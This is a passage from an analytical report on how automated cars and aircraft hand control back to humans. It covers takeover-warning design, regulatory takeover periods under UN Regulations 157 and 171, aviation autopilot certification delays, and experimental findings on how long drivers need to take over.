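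Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display. The average rating was 5.2, and the highest was 7. Drivers who saw both the boxes and the path rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than those who saw only the boxes, possibly because the display was too cluttered. The path increased trust by about 16 points on its own and 21 points with the boxes. Individual trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91. The increase in trust is worrying because the car kept failing to avoid hazards. A display that increases trust more than awareness could make a silent failure more dangerous.

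Whether the displays help people take over in time is less clear. Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures analysed, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect link through awareness. Drivers with a display reported more awareness, and drivers who reported more awareness were more likely to take over. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, knowing how it had ended, so a successful takeover may have raised the rating, rather than greater awareness leading to the takeover. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate benefit.

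Light and visibility had clearer effects. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night, and about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it at first. The paper's discussion describes greater awareness at night, but its results show the opposite.

### Look first, act later

*Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* describes warnings that first direct the driver's attention to the situation and then call for a manoeuvre. It cites an experiment in which two-stage warnings produced better takeovers, more awareness and less stress than a single warning. In another, drivers who got a request to monitor the road before the takeover request took over sooner after the takeover request, and kept a larger minimum time-to-collision, than drivers who got only the takeover request.

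Part of this advantage arises because researchers measure takeover time from the takeover request. Suppose a driver needs four seconds to look up, understand the scene and steer. With a single request, the takeover time is four seconds. If a first warning comes ten seconds before the request, the driver may look up and understand most of the scene before the request arrives. The measured time might then fall to one and a half seconds, even though the driver is no quicker. The earlier start still improves safety, although a single request issued ten seconds earlier might achieve much of the same gain. A fair test would have to give drivers the same total warning time whether they received staged warnings or a single request.

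The case for staged warnings is stronger when the system also has something to explain. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a study of drone control, reviews several driving experiments. In one, drivers braked sooner and their heart rates rose less when they heard a sound 20 seconds before the takeover request. In another, where the hazard was fog, drivers took significantly longer to grab the steering wheel if an explanation came at the same time as the request. People in a third experiment generally preferred to hear the explanation 30 seconds before the critical situation and the request 15 seconds before it. A message about fog ahead is useful while the driver has time to think about it, but it competes for attention once the driver has to steer.

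Earlier warnings are also more likely to be wrong. Suppose a car issues a first warning whenever it estimates a 20 per cent chance that the driver will have to take over within 30 seconds. Even if that estimate is accurate, no takeover will be needed within that time after four out of five warnings. If the car waits until the chance reaches 80 per cent, only one warning in five will be wrong, but much of the 30 seconds may have passed. Liang and colleagues cite research showing that drivers can mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore it. Drivers can make this mistake because they look up and see nothing wrong yet.

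A gentle first-stage warning makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the driver only has to look up. But the GPS messages on the *Royal Majesty* were gentle too, and after enough harmless dropouts the officers stopped noticing them. The first-stage warning therefore has to be right often enough that looking up seems worthwhile to the driver.

### What makes a good takeover request?

A takeover request specifies an action and can also give a deadline. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* used a simulated car whose seat reclined so that drivers could sleep. When the car needed the driver, it raised the backrest and displayed a red steering wheel with the words "Please take over!" A voice announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds, but neither message explained what was wrong. A tone sounded every five seconds and then continuously for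 the last five, after which the car came to a stop.

Designers also have to choose which senses a takeover request uses. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibration cues, describes requests that use sight, sound or touch alone and others that combine them, such as a message on the instrument panel with a warning sound. The review by Liang and colleagues lists results from a 2019 study by Yoon and colleagues that compared all the combinations. The drivers were talking on the phone or watching a video when the request came.

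| Type of request | Average takeover time, phone call (s) | Average takeover time, video (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Vibration | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Sound | 2.32 | 2.23 |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 | 1.88 |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 | 2.05 |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| All three | 2.22 | 1.95 |

Warnings that used two senses instead of one shortened takeover times by about 0.3 seconds on average, or nine metres of travel at 108 km/h. Adding a third sense did not shorten them further. Individual takeover times varied much more than this, with a standard deviation of about one second in most conditions. The strongest reason to use a second sense may be that it reaches people who would miss the first signal completely, a benefit that average takeover times do not show.

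*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) tested where to display a visual request to take over. In the experiment, 29 people typed city names or searched for shapes on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. Seven seconds before a collision, the request appeared either in the driver's line of sight, as on a head-up display, or on a screen 30 centimetres to the right of the steering wheel. Drivers who responded took an average of 2.6 seconds with the head-up display and 2.8 with the side screen. But drivers missed 15 requests on the side screen and only 3 on the head-up display. If a missed request counts as a seven-second response, the gap in average reaction time grows from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

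Gomaa and colleagues nevertheless suggest using the lower screen in critical situations, where a fast reaction matters most, but their results do not support that advice. Reactions to the head-up display were slightly slower in the more difficult driving environment, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a missed request is the worst outcome in an emergency.

The second experiment tested how early the request to take over should come. A simulated car gave 37 people 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice, with a sound, a message and a visible countdown. They were doing another task and took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel. For each length of notice, their average response time is the notice minus the average time they had left.

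| Time budget (s) | Average response time (s) | Average time left (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 3.7 | 8.3 |

Increasing the notice from four seconds to 12 lengthened the average response by only one second, so the drivers still had most of the extra time left when they took over. They rated the four-second request as more rushed. The length of the notice had no significant effect on where they looked, or on how steadily they steered or kept their speed afterwards.

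Gomaa and colleagues recommend 12 seconds in complex surroundings and 8 seconds in simple ones. Their experiment doesn't support this difference, because extra time did not help significantly more in the busy city than on the quiet country road. There was also no hazard ahead when the request came, and some participants let the countdown run out before taking over. The experiment shows how people use spare time when nothing is threatening them, but it cannot show whether four seconds would be enough in an emergency.

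### When the alarm and the release coincide

An alarm that sounds only as the automation disengages gives the person less time to react than an earlier warning would. Some takeover requests come almost as late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in situations where they could not stay in their lane. On average, one car issued its request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. The paper gives 2.72 seconds as the average reaction time in earlier research. A driver who waited for the request and reacted in that time would respond more than two seconds after the car had left its lane. Drivers already watching the road could act sooner, but the warning would help them little.

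Making a late alarm sound more urgent does not always help. Gomaa and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers responded quickly to urgent requests on straight roads, but in bends they responded more slowly to urgent requests than to non-urgent ones. A driver in a bend has to act fast and also choose the right steering angle, and an urgent alarm does not help with that choice.

Several alarms at once can also hide the problem that caused them. If several systems use the same sensor, a single fault can trigger an alarm in each, as it did for the 737 MAX crews. One message naming the sensor conflict would point the person to the common cause.

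## How much time does each hand-back design leave?

The rules for cars guarantee the driver a takeover period in conditional automation but not in partial automation.

### Partial automation guarantees no seconds

United Nations Regulation No 171 holds the driver responsible throughout, so it relies on the driver's constant readiness rather than a takeover period. The system helps to control the car in active mode, but it can also be switched on and inactive, producing no steering or speed commands. It becomes inactive when its checks indicate that it is outside its limits. If low sun pushes a camera past those limits mid-bend, the driver has only as much time to react as the road allows.

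The regulation requires the car to stop by itself only when the driver doesn't respond to repeated warnings to pay attention. This protects people when the driver has fallen asleep, but it does much less for an alert driver whose car has lost the use of its sensors, because the countdown to the stop depends on the driver's inattention, not on whether the camera is working.

Newer rules may leave drivers slightly worse placed to react. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European road safety campaign group ETSC, describes changes that a UN working party endorsed in January 2026. The changes let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while the system steers, provided the car detects that they are looking ahead. They also let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, though the driver stays legally responsible for them.

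Hands on the wheel matter in a sudden release because they resist the wheel as it straightens. A driver whose hands are free has to find the wheel first, and if that takes half a second, the car travels another 17 metres at 120 km/h. ETSC objects to asking a person to supervise for long periods and then step in "in a split second", and notes that a camera can check where drivers look but not what they are thinking about. The introduction to Regulation No 171 includes the same caveat. ETSC is campaigning against the change and offers no measurements of takeovers under the new rules, but its description of the available time is fair because nothing in the design of partial automation guarantees more than a split second.

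### Ten seconds in conditional automation

United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier or other separation between the two directions of traffic. It allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. If the driver does nothing after a takeover request, the car goes through this sequence:

| Time since the request | What the car does |
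|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, shuts off films and other entertainment on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and adds something the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Switches on the hazard lights and starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which slows the car to a stop |
| Standstill | Switches the automation off and leaves the hazard lights on |

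The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. Until they do, the car also has to run anything they would need for manual driving, such as the wipers, lights and demister, so that a driver who looks up from a film on a rainy night can see out.

These timings come from the 2023 version of the text, which regulators have since amended. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarises one amendment, on lane changes and the system's status after an engine restart.

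Ten seconds is a minimum. The regulation sets no general latest time for the stop to begin, but it does set one indirectly for events that the car knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit where the automation has to end. The car must make its request early enough to come to a standstill before the exit if nobody responds. During the stop it should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The shortest distance at which it can make the request is therefore:

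**Distance = speed × 10 s + speed² ÷ (2 × 4 m/s²)**

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the car travels 361 metres during the ten-second request and another 163 metres while braking, so it has to make the request at least 524 metres before the exit. An unresponsive driver has about 19 seconds before the car stops. At 60 km/h, the distance falls to about 200 metres and the time to 14 seconds. At either speed, a car that slows during the request needs less distance.

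The regulation's examples of unexpected events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The car must request a takeover as soon as it detects such an event, but its sensors may not reach far enough to give the driver ten seconds at full speed. Suppose a car at 130 km/h detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead. If it kept its speed, it would reach the obstacle in five and a half seconds. If it brakes steadily at 3.3 metres per second squared, it stops just short of the obstacle after 11 seconds, so the driver still gets ten seconds, though the car has almost stopped by then. The regulation allows this, because a car may slow down during a takeover request and may stop if the situation demands it.

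Slowing down also helps when the sensors get worse gradually. The regulation makes the car's maximum permitted speed depend on how well its sensors work in the current conditions. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car whose sensor range is halved has to drive about 30 per cent slower to stop within that range. With braking at 4 metres per second squared and no delay before the brakes act, a range of 100 metres permits 102 km/h and a range of 50 metres permits 72 km/h. A car that adjusts its speed in fog can therefore delay the hand-back, or make it at a lower speed, so that the car covers less road each second.

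The ten seconds are of little use to a driver who has fallen asleep, so the car has to check for that separately. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must make a takeover request. If a driver loses consciousness just after passing the check, these limits allow the car to take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15 and wait out the ten seconds of the request, so it might not begin stopping until 55 seconds after the driver passed out. At 130 km/h, it would travel almost two kilometres in that time.

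That is safe enough as long as the automation works. If a sensor fails in the same minute, the request to take over goes to somebody who cannot respond, and safety depends on whether the car can stop on its own.

### One failed sensor, or a severe failure

Regulation No. 157 treats the loss of a single sensor as an ordinary failure. The car must make a takeover request immediately and keep driving for the usual ten seconds. In effect, this requires the car to have more than one way of sensing the road, because a car that relied on a single forward camera to steer could not keep its lane for ten seconds after the camera failed.

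After a severe failure, the car may begin its minimum risk manoeuvre at once and may brake harder than 4 metres per second squared. The failure may affect the automation, as when the computer that runs it breaks down, or the whole vehicle, as when the brakes fail, a tyre suddenly loses pressure or the power supply fails. The car must still aim to let the driver take over safely, but the regulation no longer guarantees the driver a set amount of time. If the car can still brake at 6 metres per second squared, the driver has six seconds to take over at 130 km/h before the car becomes a stationary hazard on the motorway.

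A sensor failure counts as severe only if something else also affects the safe operation of the system. Suppose a radar fails in dense fog, which also shortens the cameras' range. The driver would have ten seconds to respond to either problem alone, but might have no time if both occur together. The regulation restricts the exception to very improbable failures, and manufacturers must declare in advance which ones will trigger an immediate stop. Whether fog combined with a broken radar is improbable enough is a matter of judgement, because fog is common and affects many cars at once.

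In a few cases the car may keep control for longer than the driver wants. If it's braking or swerving to avoid an imminent collision, the automation may stay on until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or ignore driver input that would cause a collision. Otherwise, someone who grabs the wheel in alarm could turn a successful emergency stop into a crash.

### Will the ten seconds last?

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car that relies on a person to take over must give that person enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with a person who fails to respond. The Act leaves the length of the period to the detailed requirements for approving each vehicle.

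While the car is driving itself, the Act protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way it drives. That protection ends when the person takes over or the transition period runs out, so a manufacturer that set the period too short would make people legally responsible for a car they had not yet managed to control.

The United Nations is moving in a similar direction. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved its first global rules for automated driving systems in June. They cover both conditional automation and cars that need no driver. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, rather than meet fixed performance metrics.

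The manufacturer does this with a safety case, a document that sets out claims about the system and the evidence for them. The UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) confirm that the rules depend more on such documents, and on monitoring cars in use, than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer would therefore argue for the length it has chosen for the takeover period.

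There are good reasons to drop the fixed number. Ten seconds is more than a driver needs on an empty, straight road and possibly too little for one absorbed in a film. A safety case can allow for the difference, for instance by having the car ask the driver to take over earlier when the driver looks drowsy. But a ten-second rule is easy to test and the same in every car. Without it, a person who rents a different model can't know that its manufacturer chose seven. The rules would be easier to check if they let manufacturers adapt the period but kept a minimum.

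The ten-second minimum in Regulation No. 157 still applies for now. The new rules come in two versions, one binding and one that serves as a template for countries with a different approval system. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the countries concerned six months to object to the binding version, provisionally numbered 185. That version counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. A related proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 once they are approved under the new rules. Manufacturers with that approval would no longer have to meet the ten-second minimum.

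According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE International proposed in April that the guidance on the new rules should state explicitly that a driver's presence does not justify a worse stop. A system would have to aim for a safe place to stop once it leaves the conditions it can handle, whether or not it counts on a person to take over.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving in force, so no federal rule guarantees American drivers a takeover period. China has been drafting its own mandatory standards for partial automation and for higher levels. It is a party to the agreement behind the template version, but that version doesn't bind the country, so the takeover period there will depend on the national standard.

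Few private buyers have been able to choose a conditionally automated car. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later raised its top speed to 95 km/h, and BMW followed in 2024 with a system for traffic up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz then left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class presented in January 2026. In China, the government approved the first two models in December 2025, one from Changan for up to 50 km/h and one from Arcfox for up to 80 km/h, both on specified roads. The ten-second rule has therefore had little testing in ordinary traffic, while millions of people drive partially automated cars that come with no such guarantee.

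### What aircraft certification assumes about pilots

Aviation regulators assume that a pilot will take a certain time to respond to a fault, and they require the aircraft to remain safe throughout that time. The autopilot doesn't have to keep flying for a set time after an alarm.

The FAA sets out these assumptions in advisory circular 25.1329, its guidance on approving autopilots in large aircraft. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, publishes closely matching guidance. In a typical test, engineers make the autopilot misbehave and the test pilot deliberately does nothing for a while. The delay depends on the phase of flight:

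| Phase of flight | Delay between recognising the fault and acting |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 s |
| Manoeuvring and approach | 1 s |
| Last part of the landing, below about 80 feet | None |

The delays get shorter because the guidance assumes that pilots pay closer attention near the ground. A pilot who may be eating or reading a chart in cruise is watching the instruments closely on approach.

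Suppose a fault makes an aircraft roll at 5 degrees a second and the pilot recognises it after one second. In cruise, with the three-second delay, the aircraft banks 20 degrees before the pilot acts, while on approach, with a one-second delay, it banks 10. If the design cannot tolerate a 20-degree bank at that point, the manufacturer has to limit how fast the autopilot can roll the aircraft, so the assumed reaction time affects the aircraft's design as well as the test.

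The three seconds allowed for acting start only when the pilots recognize the problem, which can be late, so the complete response can take far longer. The guidance distinguishes a "hardover", in which the autopilot suddenly moves a control as far as it can, from a "slowover", in which the aircraft drifts off gently. Pilots feel a hardover almost at once. In a slowover at half a degree a second, the aircraft takes 40 seconds to reach the same 20-degree bank, and the pilots may not notice for much of that time because they can barely feel a slow roll in cloud. According to the guidance, a sideways drift in cruise can go unnoticed for a considerable time unless the aircraft has a bank-angle alert.

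Like Boeing's expectation that 737 MAX pilots would take "immediate action", these figures assume that the pilot has understood what is wrong. A test pilot who knows that a fault is coming already understands most of this. The circular's fixed delay offsets some of that advantage by making the test pilot wait, but it cannot reproduce the confusion of a pilot who doesn't expect the fault.

When an autopilot switches itself off, as it may after a sensor conflict, certification rules require a warning that pilots can see and hear and cannot mistake for any other. The rules allow the disengagement to disturb the flight path only slightly in normal conditions. In rare conditions they allow a larger disturbance, but not one that takes exceptional skill to correct. Pilots get no advance notice, but the aircraft should be in trim, meaning that it roughly holds its attitude when nobody touches the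 controls. In smooth air at cruising height, that can leave them a good deal of time to react. A car in a bend has no equivalent state, because it leaves the road if its wheels are straight.

### Landing in fog

The lower an aircraft is when its autopilot disengages, the less time its pilots have to react, and during a landing that time shrinks quickly. An airliner approaching at 140 knots on the usual three-degree slope descends about 12 feet every second. From 200 feet it reaches the runway in roughly 16 seconds, and from 50 feet in four. Raising the nose just before touchdown adds a little to these times.

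Engineers therefore build automatic landing systems in two forms. After a failure, a fail-passive system disengages and leaves the aircraft in trim and on its path. It doesn't complete the landing, so a pilot has to take over. Crews typically use it down to a decision height of 50 feet. If they can't see enough of the runway at that height, they must abandon the landing and climb away.

If the system fails just below 50 feet, the pilot has about four seconds before reaching the ground and must either land by hand or climb away. The aircraft loses height before it starts to climb, because the engines need time to reach full power, and the wheels may briefly touch the runway. The design works because one pilot is following the approach with hands on the controls, the crew has rehearsed the decision in a simulator, and somebody has already seen the runway lights by this height.

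A fail-operational system can complete the landing after a single failure. It has enough duplicate parts to identify the faulty one and continue without it, much as a third airspeed sensor makes a vote possible. What happens after a failure depends on the alert height, commonly 100 or 200 feet. If a part fails above that height, the crew normally abandons the approach or continues only if visibility is good enough for a simpler system. If a part fails below it, the aircraft lands itself without the pilots intervening. A second failure would still return control to the pilots, because the system is only fail-passive after the first.

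Airlines need fail-operational systems to land in the thickest fog, where regulators let suitably equipped aircraft land even though the pilots may not see the runway before touchdown. A hand-back there would be nearly useless however quickly the pilot reacted, because four seconds are enough for a prepared pilot only if the runway lights are visible.

Regulation No. 157 similarly requires cars to keep working after losing one sensor, but only for a limited time. The car must be able to continue for at least ten seconds and then stop, so it is fail-operational just long enough for a person to take over or for the car to stop. Partial automation is closer to a fail-passive system, except that the driver has no decision height, has not rehearsed the takeover, and may have had no warning that the critical moment was near.

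### The same release in a bend and on a straight

When a car's steering support stops without notice, the driver's time to react depends largely on the road. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If the support stops in a bend, the wheels straighten at once and nobody corrects them, the car goes straight while the lane curves away.

If the bend has a radius *R* and the car travels a distance *s* in a straight line, its distance from the centre of the bend grows from *R* to √(R² + s²). For short distances, the difference is very nearly s² ÷ 2R. The car reaches the edge of the lane when this equals the spare width *d*, which gives:

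**Distance to the edge of the lane ≈ √(2Rd)**

On a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the distance is √(2 × 1,000 × 0.9), or about 42 metres. A car at 120 km/h covers that in 1.3 seconds.

On a straight road, the car leaves its lane only if it isn't pointing exactly along the lane. At 120 km/h, an error of half a degree makes it drift sideways at 0.29 metres per second, so it uses up the 0.9 metres in just over three seconds.

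| Road | Speed (km/h) | Distance to the lane edge (m) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend, radius 250 m | 80 | 21 | 1.0 |
| Bend, radius 1,000 m | 120 | 42 | 1.3 |
| Bend, radius 1,000 m | 60 | 42 | 2.5 |
| Bend, radius 3,000 m | 120 | 73 | 2.2 |
| Straight, heading error 0.5° | 120 | 103 | 3.1 |
| Straight, heading error 0.1° | 120 | 516 | 15.5 |

The distance a car covers in a bend before leaving its lane doesn't depend on its speed, so halving the speed doubles the time the driver has. That time grows with the square root of the room on each side of the car, so doubling the room gives the driver about 40 per cent more time.

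The driver must act before the car reaches the edge of the lane, because stopping its sideways movement also takes time. In the 1,000-metre bend at 120 km/h, the car reaches the edge 1.3 seconds after the release, moving sideways at 1.4 metres per second. If the driver steers back firmly, with 2 metres per second squared more sideways acceleration than the bend itself needs, they must start within about 1.0 second of the release to stay in the lane. On the straight road with the half-degree error, the sideways movement is so slow that the driver keeps practically all of the three seconds.

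A driver who needs two seconds would recover easily on the straight, but in the bend the car would already be 1.3 metres over the line and still moving outwards. Crossing the line may not cause a crash, since the next lane may be empty or there may be a hard shoulder. A real steering wheel also takes a moment to straighten, and hands resting on it slow it further. These steering delays add only fractions of a second, while the time available can differ by many seconds from one road to another.

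For the same reason, experience can mislead drivers. A driver whose car has released the steering a dozen times on straight roads has learned to expect little to happen. The thirteenth release, on a bend, may sound the same but leave a third as much time to react. A system that can still detect the road well enough to steer could avoid this by steering to the end of the bend before releasing control. If the bend continues for another 100 metres, that takes three seconds at 120 km/h.

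The table below compares the designs. The middle column shows how long the automation keeps control after it alerts the person. The last column shows what happens next, or how soon the person has to act.

| Design | Automation keeps control for | What limits the person's time |
|---|---|---|
| Partial automation, Regulation No 171 | No guaranteed time | The road and the traffic |
| The same, steering released in a 1,000 m bend at 120 km/h | 0 s | Lane edge after 1.3 s |
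| The same, on a straight with a 0.5° heading error | 0 s | Lane edge after 3.1 s |
| Conditional automation, Regulation No. 157, planned end | At least 10 s | Car must be able to stop before the planned point |
| The same, unexpected event or one failed sensor | At least 10 s, possibly while slowing | Car then stops by itself |
| The same, severe failure | No guaranteed time | Car may begin to stop at once |
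| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Long enough to take over, with no figure in the Act | Car must deal safely with a failure to respond |
| Draft UN regulation No. 185 | Depends on the manufacturer's safety case | Car must aim for a safe stop |
| Autopilot fault in cruise | No guaranteed time | Aircraft must tolerate a 3 s delay after recognition |
| Autopilot fault on approach | No guaranteed time | Aircraft must tolerate a 1 s delay after recognition |
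| Fail-passive landing, failure at 50 feet | 0 s | Runway after about 4 s |
| Fail-operational landing, one failure below the alert height | Until the aircraft has landed | No takeover needed |

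## How long does a person need to take over?

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found no takeover time that holds in every situation. Researchers recommend time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds, so the ten seconds in Regulation No. 157 is in the middle.

The review compares eleven experiments with fixed time budgets:

| Year | Speed (km/h) | Budgets tested (s) | Average takeover time (s) | Budget recommended (s) |
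|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 120 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | At least 7 |
| 2015 | 72 | 2, 5, 8 | Not reported | 5 |
| 2015 | 100 | 10 | 3.5 (median) | 10 |
| 2016 | 120 | 7 | 1.91 to 4.28 (range) | More than 7 |
| 2017 | 72 | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 7.5 |
| 2018 | Not reported | 3, 6, 10, 15, 30, 60 | 2 to 3 (range) | 10 |
| 2020 | 130 | 4, 7 | 1.5 to 3.5 (range) | 7 |
| 2021 | 110 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 8 |
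| 2022 | 97 | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 7 |
| 2023 | 64 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | At least 8 |
| 2024 | 60 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 15 |

Recommended time budgets vary much more than takeover times, partly because the recommendations depend on which budgets researchers tested. In eight of the eleven experiments, researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. Comparing four seconds with seven can show that seven is better, but it can't show whether seven is enough.

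Researchers also judged the time budgets by different standards. Liang and colleagues mention a study in which older people were asked how the takeover felt and preferred 45 seconds to 15. In the 2018 experiment, researchers looked for a budget that was efficient as well as safe and accepted ten seconds. Speed also made a difference in another study, where seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

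Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time budget suits everyone, and they would prefer the car to set one for each takeover. They also argue that results get worse again when the budget is unnecessarily long, because the takeover becomes inefficient. They sketch the relationship as a curve without numbers, which falls only gently for long budgets because safety stays high. The review therefore gives a stronger reason to avoid short budgets than long ones.

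### Where the average of 2.72 seconds comes from

The most comprehensive average comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. Its 520 takeover times, each the average for one group of people in one set of conditions, had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

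Those figures come from very different experiments. In one of the quickest, participants only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, which took them 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, the car counted down from 60 seconds, so participants had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not suitable for deciding what time budget is safe.

Tests on public roads have produced shorter times. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers in automated cars from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton note in *Transition to Manual* (2017) that Google reported an average of 0.84 seconds over 272 events.

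Liang and colleagues take the gap between 1.14 and 2.72 seconds as a sign that simulators and real cars give different results. That may be true, but the drivers also differed. Google's were professionals whose job was to watch the car and step in. Their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would respond. They are probably shorter than most private drivers would manage even with partial automation, because few private drivers supervise as closely as someone paid to do it.

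### Five seconds or seven

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports the first experiment in the table. Many later researchers copied its definition of a first deliberate input. The 32 drivers were BMW employees, with an average age of 28, and they sat in a moving simulator at BMW. The simulated car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while they did a visual search task on a tablet. The researchers told them that the automation was flawless and that they didn't need to watch it unless it issued a request for help.

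After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash blocking the right-hand lane, just as the takeover request sounded. Half the drivers were five seconds from the crash and half were seven. Gold and colleagues left out four people who had noticed the crash early, and compared the other 28 with 13 people who had driven the same route by hand.

| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
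|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking (s) | 2.06 | 3.10 |
| First deliberate steering (s) | 2.27 | 3.65 |
| First input of either kind (s) | 2.10 | 2.89 |
| Time left after the first input (s) | 2.90 | 4.11 |
| Acceleration from braking and steering (m/s²) | 6.81 | 5.67 |
| The same, for people driving by hand (m/s²) | 2.89 | 1.78 |

The drivers with seven seconds reacted about 0.8 seconds later than those with five, but still had 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. At 120 km/h, they were 137 metres from the crash at their first input, compared with 97 metres for the other group. Stopping in 137 metres takes a deceleration of about 4.1 metres per second squared, and stopping in 97 takes 5.7, which is hard braking even on a dry road.

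Three drivers in the five-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority of drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was empty, but some of these successful takeovers could have ended in collisions if a car had been in the blind spot.

Gold and colleagues concluded that even seven seconds did not make up for the driver having been disengaged from driving. Drivers given seven seconds braked and swerved about three times as hard as people who had been driving by hand. The difference in acceleration between the two time budgets (6.81 versus 5.67) was not statistically significant. Later experiments with distracted drivers nevertheless often used seven seconds.

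### When nobody is in a hurry

A planned takeover before a motorway exit is probably more common than a crash suddenly appearing ahead. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) pointed out in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* that researchers had concentrated on emergencies. They tested 26 drivers in a simulator with no deadline for taking over. The drivers either watched the system or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. They responded more slowly, and their times varied more, when they had been reading. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that the median takeover took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on what the driver was doing.

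Eriksson, Banks and Stanton then compared a simulator with a real road. They put 12 people in a Tesla Model S on English motorways and gave them the same kind of request as 26 people in the simulator. A voice said "please resume control", and the drivers were to take over only when they felt it was safe.

| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest takeover (s) | 1.97 | 1.21 |
| Median (s) | 4.56 | 3.08 |
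| Slowest takeover (s) | 25.75 | 15.41 |

The slowest takeover in the simulator lasted more than five times as long as the median. At 70 mph, the speed limit on these roads, a car travels about 140 metres in the median time and 800 metres in the longest. Some of this delay was deliberate, since the researchers had told people not to rush. But a designer can't assume that every driver will hurry, particularly if the request doesn't explain what is wrong. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) summarises the researchers' advice to plan for the whole range of times, not just the average.

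Drivers took over about a second and a half sooner on the motorway than in the simulator, but real traffic may not be the reason. The motorway drivers had extra training, which the insurance required, and were told to monitor Autopilot. They could take over by braking or steering, whereas the simulator drivers had to press a button on a screen in the centre of the dashboard.

Eriksson and colleagues also found a strong correlation between the simulator times and the motorway times, and took it as support for using simulators in this research. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds because they sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and any two lists sorted this way will rise together. It shows that the two sets of times were spread out similarly, but not that the same things slow people down in a simulator and on a road.

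### Up to forty seconds to steady the car

The first deliberate input is only the start of manual driving. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured how long drivers took to settle down afterwards. They analysed data from 37 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds, on a motorway with gentle bends and a target speed of 70 mph. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. The driver then drove manually for a minute before the automation came back on.

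After both kinds of release, drivers made few small steering corrections for about ten seconds. They then made a great many, and their steering and lane position became steady only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers about 1.2 kilometres in that time.

Merat and colleagues describe the first 10 to 15 seconds as a lag before drivers resumed control. The drivers almost certainly did some steering in that time, because at this speed an unsteered car would have left its lane within a few seconds, even in a gentle bend. They were probably holding a rough course without making the fine corrections of normal driving.

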